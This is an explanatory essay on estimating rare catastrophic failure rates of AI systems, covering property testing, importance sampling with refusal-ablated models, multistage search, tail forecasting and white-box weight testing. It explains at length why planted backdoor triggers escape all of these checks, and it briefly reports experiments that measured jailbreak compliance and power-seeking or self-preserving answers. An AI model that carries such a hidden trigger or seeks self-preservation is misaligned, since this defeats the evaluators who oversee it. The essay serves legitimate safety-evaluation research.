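*Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, April 2026) shows how to do better when the inputs are n normally distributed real numbers instead of bits. One of the paper's testers relies on the fact that a halfspace has the smallest boundary of any region with the same probability p. It draws yes-inputs, perturbs each one slightly and queries f on the result. If f is far from a halfspace, its region has too much boundary, and too many of the perturbed inputs fall outside it. The number of queries depends on log(1/p) and ε but not on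 n, whereas an ordinary tester with a lower threshold needs a number that grows as a power of 1/p. However, the stated bound is log¹³(1/p)/ε¹⁴, which exceeds 10^28 for p = one in a million and ε = 10%, before constant factors. The tester also needs an accurate estimate of p, and estimating p with uniform queries takes at least about 1/p of them.

Another of their testers needs only a lower bound on p, but its complexity grows with √n. It estimates p by measuring how strongly the samples lean in a common direction. Among regions of a given size, halfspaces lean most, and smaller halfspaces lean more than larger ones. The estimate is therefore about right if f is a halfspace and too high if f is far from one. When the estimate is too high, f's region has more boundary than the tester predicts, so the tester rejects.

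### From yes-inputs to failures

In their paper on DNF formulas, Chen and colleagues name fault detection as an application of relative distance, but their theorems are about yes/no functions in general. The following application to safety testing is an inference from the definitions.

Let f output 1 on the inputs where a system fails. The only function with the property "never fails" is the constant 0, which differs from f on exactly the failing inputs. The relative distance is therefore Y/Y = 1 for every system that ever fails, whether it fails on one input or on half of them. A single call to the sample source shows whether the system ever fails, because it returns either a failing input or the symbol for no failures. But the definition assumes that this source always finds a failure if one exists, which moves the difficulty from testing to obtaining failing examples. No evaluator has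 such a source for a system with no known failures, and building one from uniform queries takes about 1/p queries for each failure.

Relative distance is useful once the evaluator has found some failures and wants to know whether a filter could block the rest with a simple rule. If the failure set is a conjunction, the filter only has to check a fixed set of bits, and if it is a DNF formula with s terms, the filter needs a list of s triggers. If the failure set is far from all such rules, looking for a simple filter is a waste of time.

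For a particular filter g, relative distance counts both the failures that the filter lets through and the harmless inputs that it blocks. Failing examples reveal only the first kind of error, since a filter that blocks everything handles all of them correctly. The junta tester of Chen and colleagues deals with this by choosing, among the candidate rules that fit the samples, the one with the fewest yes-inputs. It then queries f on inputs where that rule outputs 1. An evaluator can check a filter in a similar way:

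- Draw 300 failing inputs and check that the filter blocks them all.
- Draw 300 inputs that the filter blocks and check that the system fails on all of them.

If both checks succeed, the filter misses fewer than 1% of the failures, and fewer than 1% of the inputs it blocks are harmless, each with 95% confidence. If the system failed on at most one input in a million without the filter, it fails on at most one in 100 million with it. Establishing that rate by running the filtered system on uniform inputs would take about 300 million queries without a failure.

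Relative distance treats missed failures and blocked harmless inputs as equally bad, which is inappropriate for catastrophes. If 20 bits make up the trigger, a filter that checks only 19 of them blocks every failure and an equal number of harmless inputs. Its relative distance from the failure set is 1, the same as having no filter. A filter that checks all 20 bits and one irrelevant bit lets half the failures through, yet its distance is only 1/2. The 19-bit filter is safer, and it needlessly blocks only about one input in a million. An evaluator should therefore report the rate of missed failures and the rate of blocked harmless inputs separately.

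The averaging problem also returns on a smaller scale. Suppose the system has a second trigger of 40 other bits. Inputs that contain only the second trigger make up about a millionth of the failure set, so f is extremely close in relative distance to the conjunction for the first trigger. A tester may accept f as a conjunction, and 300 random failing inputs will almost certainly all contain the first trigger. Filtering out inputs with that trigger would leave about 2^60 failing inputs. The evaluator could then treat the filtered system as a new function, whose failures all come from the second trigger, but would need a new source of failing examples.

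### Incident logs and red-team finds as sample sources

In practice, failing examples come from incident logs or from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Neither source samples the failure set uniformly. An incident log contains failures in proportion to how often their inputs occur in use and how likely somebody is to notice and report them. A red team finds failures where it looks, and may record many variants of one successful attack, so a thousand recorded failures may carry no more information than a few independent draws.

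The evaluator can't tell how common failures are from the failures it collects, however many there are. Chen and colleagues use this in their first paper on relative distance to construct an artificial property that is hard to test. A function has the property if its number of yes-inputs is a multiple of 2^(2n/3). Every function is very close to the property in Hamming distance, so an ordinary tester can always accept. But under relative distance a tester needs about 2^(n/3) samples or queries, because it can't tell a random set of 2^(2n/3) yes-inputs from a random set half that size.

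A bias towards common inputs can be useful. The work on normally distributed inputs shows that relative distance makes sense for non-uniform distributions, and a log with complete reporting would be a fair sample of the failures in real use. If a filter blocks 300 out of 300 independent failures from such a log, it probably stops at least 99% of the failures that users currently encounter. This result provides little evidence about the failures that an attacker could cause.

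Biased samples can also make irrelevant features look like part of a trigger. Suppose the trigger consists of 20 bits, but all the logged failures come from one customer, whose requests always have the same values in five other bits. All 25 bits are then constant throughout the log, however long it is. A filter that checks all 25 would let through 31/32 of the failure set, or about 97%. The evaluator can correct this mistake by flipping the bits of one logged failure one at a time, as before, because the failure will persist when any of the five irrelevant bits is flipped.

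Some testers tolerate small errors in their samples. Chen and colleagues show that their conjunction tester still works with a slightly imperfect source, and the DNF tester relies on approximate sources that it simulates for each cluster. A log that omits a whole group of failures is much further from a uniform sample of the failure set. If each failing input is at most R times as likely in a uniform draw from the failure set as in a draw from the log, then the filter's true miss rate is at most R times the rate measured on the log, by the same reasoning as for a change in the distribution of inputs. But R is infinite if some failures can never appear in the log, such as those set off by a trigger that an attacker has planted but not yet used.

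## Sampling where failures are more likely

An evaluator can also keep the failure rate p as the measure and change only how they choose test inputs. In importance sampling, they draw inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, which yields more failures per query, and then reweight the results to recover the rate under the original distribution. Auditors who sample payments by value do something similar, but they want the harm-weighted rate rather than p.

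Let D be the distribution of inputs in real use, and let Q, the proposal, be the distribution that the evaluator draws from. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise. The evaluator draws x₁, …, x_n from Q and computes

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = D(x)/Q(x).

The weight w(x) cancels the extra frequency with which Q produces x. Each term has the right average, because

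Σ Q(x) × (D(x)/Q(x)) × f(x) = Σ D(x) f(x) = p.

The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that Q gives some probability to every failing input that D can produce. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × (Σ D(x)²/Q(x) − p²), with the sum over failing inputs.

If Q is the same as D, the variance is the usual p(1 − p)/n. If Q produced only failing inputs, in proportion to their probability under D, the variance would be zero, because every sampled input would then be a failure with weight exactly p. Building that proposal would require already knowing the failure set, so evaluators look for an approximation.

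Suppose a system that reads documents fails on 1% of handwritten ones and on nothing else, and one request in 10,000 is handwritten. Its failure rate is one in a million. An evaluator who suspects handwriting draws half the test requests from the handwritten ones and half from the rest, so each handwritten request has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 queries, the evaluator expects 5,000 handwritten requests and 50 failures. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need 50 million queries for the same precision.

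### What the proposal has to reach

Now suppose that one typed request in a million also causes a failure, so the true rate is about two in a million. The test includes only 5,000 typed requests, so it has a 0.5% chance of finding one of these failures. The other 99.5% of the time, the estimate is about one in a million, half the true rate, and the calculated standard error does not reflect the missed failures. If the test does find a typed failure, that failure's weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions is correct, but an evaluator normally runs the test once.

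Importance sampling also doesn't strengthen a clean result when the kind of failure is unknown. If no failing input has a weight above W, each draw from Q has at least a p/W chance of finding a failure, so n clean queries rule out failure rates above 3W/n. In the example, 10,000 clean queries rule out a failure rate above 6 in 100 million, as a share of all requests, for failures on handwritten requests. For typed requests, the limit is 6 in 10,000, twice as high as plain sampling would give. The probabilities in D and Q both add up to 1, so Q can't make every input more likely than D does, and some input always has a weight of at least 1.

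A proposal can reach the failures often and still give a bad estimate. Take the system that fails when 20 particular bits of its 100-bit input are all 1, with uniform inputs in real use. An evaluator who suspects that the trigger consists of 1s might set every bit to 1 with probability 0.9. About 12% of the draws would cause a failure, instead of one in a million. But the weights also depend on the 80 irrelevant bits. Most failing inputs in real use have about 40 zeros among those bits, while the proposal typically produces eight. With 10,000 queries and more than a thousand failures, the estimate is typically over 100,000 times too low. Even the best common probability for all the bits, 5/9, reduces the number of queries needed by a factor of only about three compared with uniform sampling.

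Plain sampling would take 105 million queries to give a standard error of 10%. An evaluator who knew the 20 bits could get the same standard error with about 720 queries by changing only those bits' probabilities, but would have little need for the test.

### Steering a language model towards harmful answers

Importance sampling requires the probability of each sample under both distributions. We can't get this from a log of real requests, because nobody has a formula for the probability of a request. It is easier to get for a language model's answers, because the model calculates a probability for each word it generates, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer.

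Angell and colleagues, who got harmful answers from seemingly safe models by sampling repeatedly, use this method to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed request. They sample from a less safe version of the same model. To make it, they compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find a direction that separates the two, and partly remove that direction from the activations as the model runs. This makes the model less likely to refuse.

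Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal further from the original model, so the weights vary more. As with the irrelevant bits, small differences multiply over a long answer. Angell and colleagues limit the mismatch by mixing the two models' probabilities for each word and by switching to the original model after the first few words. Mixing also ensures that the proposal can produce every answer the original can. They choose the strength of each adjustment using a tenth of the requests and apply the same settings to all requests.

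On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 steered answers mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including even one failure. The method also worked for estimating how often answers to harmless but leading questions contained flattery or made-up facts, and there it helped most when the behavior was rare.

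Direct sampling can check an estimate only when the failure is common enough to appear in the samples. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples from the comparison. Their lowest published estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, have therefore not been checked directly. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes affect its estimates.

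Rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so an estimate that is accurate for one wording can be wrong for another. Angell and colleagues confirmed this by ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the most harmful of its 25 rewordings. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the worst rewordings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 17% to 64%. To estimate a failure rate over real use, an evaluator must therefore average over requests as well as answers.

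### Searching among the inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier compared methods for the case where the input is random but the model's output is fixed once the input is given. They used transformers, the usual type of language model, with one, two and four layers, which is tiny by current standards. A "failure" meant that the model chose one particular token, a word or word fragment, as the next one. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal strings, with each token drawn independently.

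For most combinations of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once. They compared four methods:

- One form of importance sampling makes tokens likelier if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately.
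- Another takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs on which the target scores highly.
- A third method splits the network's final internal state on each input into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. The 65,000 runs yield about 4 billion artificial states, which represent the real ones well only if the two parts are independent.
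- The simplest method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads off the chance that the gap closes.

The table gives the average loss. The loss is zero for an exact estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
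| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even a loss of 1.5 is equivalent to overestimating every probability about elevenfold. These losses also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An evaluator looking for an unknown catastrophe has no such tokens.

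### Reaching a rare event in stages

An evaluator can also reach a rare event through a series of more common ones. The evaluator ranks inputs by how close they come to failure, keeps the worst tenth, explores nearby inputs, and repeats. The failure rate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to rare next tokens.

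Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to whole answers with a method called RARETRAP, which needs no access to the tested model's weights. It works as follows:

1. Draw 200 normally distributed random numbers, and convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens by a fixed rule based on the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. This defines the prompt distribution exactly, although the prompts are random strings of tokens and don't resemble real requests.
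2. Run the tested model on 1,000 such prompts and score the severity of each answer.
3. Keep the 100 most severe cases. Starting from each, change the random numbers slightly, and accept the new prompt only if its answer is at least as severe as the mildest of the 100. Continue until there are 1,000 cases again, which takes 900 new queries.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the cases reach the target severity.

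One target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For OLMo-3-7B, with its own vocabulary as the surrogate, the longest tenth of answers had at least 479 tokens. Among prompts that reached that length, a tenth reached 992 tokens, and 38.5% of prompts at that stage reached 20,000. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%, from 2,800 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have found about 11 such answers, so RARETRAP's advantage at this rate is small. It is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where RARETRAP estimated the rate of answers over 6,000 tokens as 2.3 in 10,000 from 3,700 queries. The same number of direct samples would have produced fewer than one such answer on average.

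Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for overlong answers and for extreme repetition, using two surrogates for each model. In 16 of the 40 cases, the behavior was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough to estimate its rate, and Phi-4-reasoning exceeded the length limit on all 200. The lowest estimated rate was 4 in 10,000. Changing the surrogate could change an estimate by a factor of up to about 100, so the paper describes its figures as reference measures, not as rates to expect in deployment.

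Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times in each of four configurations and compared the results with direct sampling. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these comparisons, and say the method remains unvalidated for much rarer events. They also warn that ties in the severity score can bias the estimate. One run on Qwen3-14B, with half as many random numbers per prompt, completed a stage without raising its threshold. That run used 5,500 queries in total, and they report no estimate for it.

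### Extrapolating from a less safe model

The remaining methods fit a curve to failures that are common enough to measure and extend it to rarer ones. In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri report that they needed up to 30 times fewer sampled answers than direct sampling to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests. They used a second version of the model with its refusal direction removed.

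A language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri blend the two models' scores, with a share α from the original model and 1 − α from the unsafe one. As α rises towards 1, the blended model complies less often, and once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. They measure the rate at values of α where compliance is common enough to observe, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1.

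Suppose a model complies with a request 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7. The line then falls tenfold for every 0.1 increase in α, and predicts a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model. If the second measurement were 2%, the prediction would be about one in 6,000. With 100 answers at each point, chance could easily produce two harmful answers instead of one. More points reduce this error, but the line may not stay straight.

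The 30-fold saving applies to sorting requests, not to estimating rates accurately. Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method separated those that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. A method that underestimated every rate by a factor of ten would sort the requests equally well. Their method also beat importance sampling, but for that comparison they sampled directly from the unsafe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to reduce variance. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and that the method needs a version of the model in which the failure is common.

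### Forecasting the worst request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over requests instead. Let r(x) again be the chance that a single answer to request x shows the harmful behavior. They call this the elicitation probability. Most requests in a small test may have tiny values of r(x), but the largest values show how the risk grows as the number of requests increases.

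Jones and colleagues convert each r(x) into a score, s = −ln(−ln r(x)), which rises with r(x). According to extreme value theory, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. They assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel type. Far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the fraction of requests above a given score then falls linearly with the score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that one request in n exceeds.

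This means that −ln r shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that one request in 100 has r above e^(−20), about 2 in a billion, and one in 1,000 has r above e^(−10), about 5 in 100,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold step, so the forecast is that one request in 10,000 has r above e^(−5), or 0.7%, and one in 100,000 has r above e^(−2.5), or 8%. A test of 1,000 requests might therefore produce no harmful answers, yet its results could still be used to predict that a larger deployment will receive requests that fail 8% of the time.

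Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. To avoid repeated sampling, they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword as r(x). They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest r(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

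In a smaller experiment, they estimated r(x) by repeated sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained the key information. The forecasts for the worst request were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether that request would fail more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the instruction that sets up an assistant's role and counted a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question as a failure. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had raised the probability of failure above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

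The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but checking that directly would take millions to billions of queries. They assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and they note that a test may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. Pernice and Aranguri add that the pattern may reflect how the harmfulness of prompts varies within a dataset more than how a model behaves in a given situation.

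### A trigger with no near misses

These methods save queries only if there is some sign of where failures are before the failures are frequent enough to count. The sign may be an answer that is almost bad enough to be a failure, a request that fails occasionally, or a modified model that fails more often. Fitting a curve also assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the sampled range.

The system with the 20-bit trigger gives no such sign, because it behaves the same when 19 of the 20 bits are 1 as when none of them are. If the evaluator searches in stages, all the sampled inputs tie for severity, so the tenth kept as the worst is arbitrary and the search moves at random. If the system had the same failure rate of one in a million but its answers grew slightly longer with each trigger bit that was set, ranking inputs by length would lead the search to the trigger in about six stages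 and 6,000 queries.

A forecast can miss the trigger even when the fitted line is accurate for ordinary requests. Suppose that the system also fails by chance on ordinary requests, and that its tail is perfectly regular apart from the trigger. One ordinary request in 100 has r above e^(−40), and one in 1,000 has r above e^(−35). Extending the line gives a forecast of about 2 in 100 million for the worst of 100 million requests. But about 95 of those requests contain the trigger, and each of them causes a failure. A test of 1,000 uniformly random requests has a 99.9% chance of not containing the trigger, and the fitted line is then the same as for a system without one. A better fit or more runs per request would not help, because the ten highest scores contain no information about the trigger.

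Importance sampling does not avoid the 1/p lower bound, which applies however the evaluator chooses the queries. No proposal distribution can therefore reliably find a trigger with unknown positions and values in fewer than about a million queries. Steering the model doesn't change this if the trigger is in the request. An estimate for a request without the trigger can be accurate and very low, and a model with weakened refusals may not show the behavior that the trigger switches on.

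When importance sampling gives a high estimate, it supplies examples of the failure that the evaluator can check. A low estimate bounds the probability of only those failures that the proposal distribution or the fitted curve could have detected. It can replace millions of ordinary queries if the evaluator has good reason to think that failures develop gradually, but it can't rule out a planted trigger.

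Failing inputs may be infeasible to find even when their probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of 2^−256. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, presents such cases as a reason to study estimates that use a network's internal workings and don't depend on finding a failure.

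## Testing the network's weights instead of its answers

Every test described so far runs the system and judges its answers. Some also use the system's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what a network computes, but only to steer the search or to extrapolate from the runs. An evaluator who can read the weights, which is called white-box access, could look for the failure itself there. The 1/p bound doesn't apply to such an evaluator, because its proof assumes that two systems look the same until a query lands in the failure set, and their weights may differ before any query is made.

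*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) extends property testing to a model in which each query reads one of the network's weights.

### Distance measured in weights

Their basic network has n input bits, one layer of m hidden nodes, and a single yes/no output. A weight between −1 and 1 connects each input bit to each hidden node, and another connects each hidden node to the output. The network computes its output as follows:

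1. Each hidden node adds up its weights from the input bits that are 1. If the sum is negative, the node replaces it with 0, an operation called ReLU.
2. The output node multiplies each hidden node's value by that node's output weight and adds up the results.
3. The network outputs 1 if this total is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise.

If 1 stands for a catastrophic output, "always outputs 0" is the property "never fails".

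A network is (ε, δ)-close to a function if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can reduce its failure rate, the fraction of inputs on which it differs from the function, to at most δ. Otherwise it is (ε, δ)-far. With probability at least 2/3, a tester must accept a network that computes the function exactly and reject one that is (ε, δ)-far from it.

Czumaj and Sohler prove that deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, even for someone who has read every weight, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Their proof uses a network with only three hidden nodes, whose weights encode a list of whole numbers. The network outputs 1 exactly when its input describes a way to split the list into two groups with equal sums.

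### How the tester decides

The tester for "always outputs 0" examines a small random part of the network:

1. Pick s input nodes and t hidden nodes at random. Read the weights between them and the output weights of the chosen hidden nodes.
2. Multiply the small network's total by nm/(st), which makes it an estimate of the full network's total.
3. Subtract a bias of εnm/16 to allow for sampling error.
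4. Reject if any setting of the s input bits, with all other input bits at 0, makes the result positive. Otherwise accept.

This works because a network that is far from always outputting 0 must have some input with a large total. Suppose the total never exceeded εnm/8. If fewer than εm hidden nodes have positive output weights, setting those weights to 0 gives a network that never outputs 1. Otherwise, changing the output weights of εm of these nodes to −1 and all their incoming weights to 1 makes each one subtract the number of 1s in the input, which is more than n/4 for all but a fraction e^(−n/16) of inputs. The total then falls by at least εnm/8, so the network outputs 0 on nearly all inputs. In both cases, the original network was therefore close to always outputting 0.

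A far network therefore has an input with a total above εnm/8. The tester estimates that total from its sample to within εnm/16 with high probability, so the estimate stays positive after the tester subtracts the bias.

If the network always outputs 0, no input has a positive total, but a sampling error could make a total appear positive. The tester tries 2^s settings, so the chance of a large error on each must be well below 2^−s. This requires t to be proportional to s/ε². Since s is about 1/ε², t is about 1/ε⁴, and the tester reads about 1/ε⁶ weights.

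### The number of weights to read

If λ is the accepted chance of error, the full bound is

O(ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε⁶) queries.

It doesn't depend on the size of the network or on δ. For ε = 0.1 and λ = 1/3, the expression comes to about 12 million weights, ignoring the constant factor.

However, the constant is about 10^22 weights with the sample sizes stated in the algorithm, because the tester would pick about 360 million input nodes and 37 trillion hidden nodes. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to optimise these sizes, but even the smallest samples that meet their proof's conditions involve about 10^18 weights. The largest language models have trillions of weights, so an evaluator would read them all instead. The query count also leaves out the work of checking 2^s settings, which is the original NP-hard problem on a smaller network.

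The number of queries grows rapidly with the number of hidden layers, ℓ. Apart from logarithmic and constant factors, it grows as ε^(−8ℓ), which at ε = 0.1 is 10^16 for two hidden layers and 10^80 for ten. The theorem also requires very wide layers. With two hidden layers and δ = one in a million, each needs at least about 15 billion nodes. The theorem shows that, for a fixed number of layers, the number of queries need not grow with the size of the network, but it doesn't provide a practical audit.

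### Failures too rare for input sampling

The theorem allows δ to be as small as e^(−n/16), which is about 7 × 10^−28 for 1,000-bit inputs. For 100-bit inputs the smallest δ is 0.2%, which is too large to cover a failure rate of one in a million. Unlike the number of inputs that must be sampled, the weight tester's bound doesn't grow as the failure rate falls.

Czumaj and Sohler construct a network to show the difference. It has two groups of input bits, the second twice as large as the first, and fails by outputting 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many 1s as the second. With a million input bits and ε = 9 in a million, the groups contain 30,000 and 60,000 bits. A random input has about 15,000 ones in the first group and 30,000 in the second, which is far from the required ratio. The failure rate is below 10^−1600, so uniform sampling will in practice never find a failure.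 But the failure involves so many weights that changing a fraction ε of them cannot remove it, so the weight tester must reject the network with high probability.

The comparison is less favorable to weight testing in practice. The proof covers only ε below 2^−16, where 1/ε⁶ is more than 10^28, so the tester would have to read all of this network's trillion or so weights. The exponential lower bound also applies only to uniform sampling. If an evaluator tried inputs with a single 1, the network would fail whenever the 1 was in the first group, which happens 3% of the time. About 100 such inputs would therefore reveal the failure with 95% probability.

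### Stricter versions of the test

The tester described above has two-sided error, so it may reject a network that never fails. A rejection also doesn't provide a failing input, because an input that produces a positive result in the small network may not produce one in the full network.

Czumaj and Sohler prove that a tester with one-sided error must read a number of weights proportional to m. If it reads too few, some choice of the unread weights would make the network always output 0, so the tester has to accept. Their one-sided tester reads about m/ε² weights, up to logarithmic factors. It samples input nodes but reads their weights to every hidden node, and it rejects only when it finds an input on which the real network outputs 1.

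They also consider a distribution-free version, in which δ measures the failure rate under an unknown distribution D. The tester can draw inputs from D and read them bit by bit. Even to test whether the network always outputs 0, it needs at least about n^(1−1/k) queries for every constant k, which is nearly proportional to n.

In the simplest case of the proof, the input bits form secret pairs, and every input from D has 1s in one pair and 0s elsewhere. Half of the hidden nodes push the total up and half push it down. In the failing networks, the two bits of a pair have identical weights to the nodes that push the total up, so their effects reinforce each other. In the safe networks, these weights are independent. The tester can't distinguish the two kinds of network until it reads weights from both bits of some pair, which takes about √n queries. Samples from D help little, because finding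 the two 1s in a sample takes many reads. Using larger groups of bits instead of pairs raises the exponent of n from 1/2 towards 1.

### A failure that one weight can carry

Czumaj and Sohler don't discuss triggers, but their definitions suggest that a network can pass the test and still have a rare failure. If only a few weights cause the failure, changing them removes it, so the network counts as close to one without it, however harmful the failure is.

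The 20-bit trigger fits into this model. One hidden node copies the first trigger bit and has an output weight of 1. For each of the other 19 trigger bits, another hidden node has value 1 when the first trigger bit is 1 and that other bit is 0, with an output weight of −1. The total is 1 if all 20 bits are 1, and otherwise 0 or less. Setting just the first node's output weight to 0 removes the failure.

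Suppose this network has 100 input bits and 1,000 hidden nodes, and all the remaining output weights are 0. At ε = 0.1, the tester's samples would be larger than the network, so the tester would read every weight. It would then compare a total of at most 1 with a bias of 625 and accept.

Suppose we remove the 19 nodes with negative output weights. The network then fails on the half of all inputs whose first trigger bit is 1. The tester still accepts it, because changing one weight would repair it. Five random inputs would expose this failure with 97% probability, so testing the weights can't replace testing the answers.

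Lowering ε would not solve the problem. A tester would have to reject a failure carried by one weight only if ε were below 1/m, and the theorem covers only larger values. The distance is also very lenient at ε = 0.1. Czumaj and Sohler prove that for δ = one in a million, every network with more than several thousand input bits and at least ten hidden nodes is close either to a network that always outputs 0 or to one that outputs 1 on every input except all 0s. Changing a tenth of the weights can therefore make almost any such network either nearly harmless or nearly always harmful, so knowing that a network is within that distance of a safe one is not very reassuring.

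### Deducing the failure rate from the structure

One can also calculate the failure rate from the weights, without measuring how many of them would have to change. Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs while at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since pursued this idea mainly through theory.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a model together with a catastrophe detector, which acts as the judge and labels each output 1 or 0. The goal is to estimate the failure rate p, which is the average label, from the structure of the model, the detector and the input distribution. A developer could then train the model to lower that estimate while searching for input distributions that raise it.

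As an example, suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds on one input in a million. If the structure shows that the conditions are independent, then

p = 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

An evaluator would need to sample about 10^18 runs to see one catastrophe. Estimating the conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total. This is a minimum, since there is a 37% chance that a given condition never occurs in a million runs. For a standard error of 10% on each condition, the evaluator would need about 100 million runs per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^18.

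The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a single trigger caused all three, they would always occur together, and the true failure rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Measuring each condition's frequency separately cannot reveal a shared trigger, so the evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure.

### The matching sampling principle

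ARC conjectures that structural estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that each network architecture has a single estimator that matches sampling for any choice of weights, when given a short explanation of the structure of the network with those weights. The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights.

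Let μ be the network's average output over uniformly random inputs, σ² the variance of that output, and G the estimate. If G takes about as much computation as S runs of the network, the principle requires

(G − μ)² ≤ σ²/S.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over S random inputs.

As stated, an explanation could satisfy this by simply containing the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, called the context, which the explanation cannot depend on. The estimator has to answer a separate question for each context, and its accuracy counts on average over random contexts:

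average over c of (G(c) − μ(c))² ≤ (average over c of σ²(c)) / S.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Michael Winer, in a June 2026 overview of ARC's research, explains it as a ban on assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. Suppose an estimator knows nothing about the network's structure beyond a rough argument that the average output is 0. It then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2^n, since it has found no reason why the other inputs should behave like those 100.

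ARC argues that such an estimator should be able to do as well as sampling because any discrepancy too large to be chance must have a structural cause that an explanation can describe. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a rough calculation predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the cause is that only ten of the bits matter, the explanation can include which ones, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations of them.

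An estimator can match sampling and still miss rare catastrophes. For a yes/no failure with probability p, σ² is p(1 − p), and an estimate of 0 has a squared error of p². This satisfies the first inequality whenever p is below about 1/S, so an estimator that reported 0 for every rarer failure would still match sampling. ARC expects estimators that match sampling in every case to do much better when a network has a lot of structure, as trained networks do. Detecting rare failures depends on this hope, which isn't part of the inequality.

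### Results on random and trained networks

By late 2025, ARC had an algorithm for estimating the probability that a random vector lies on the required side of each of several randomly chosen planes through the origin. This equals the probability that a random one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. The algorithm considers one plane at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation to the region on the required side of every plane so far.

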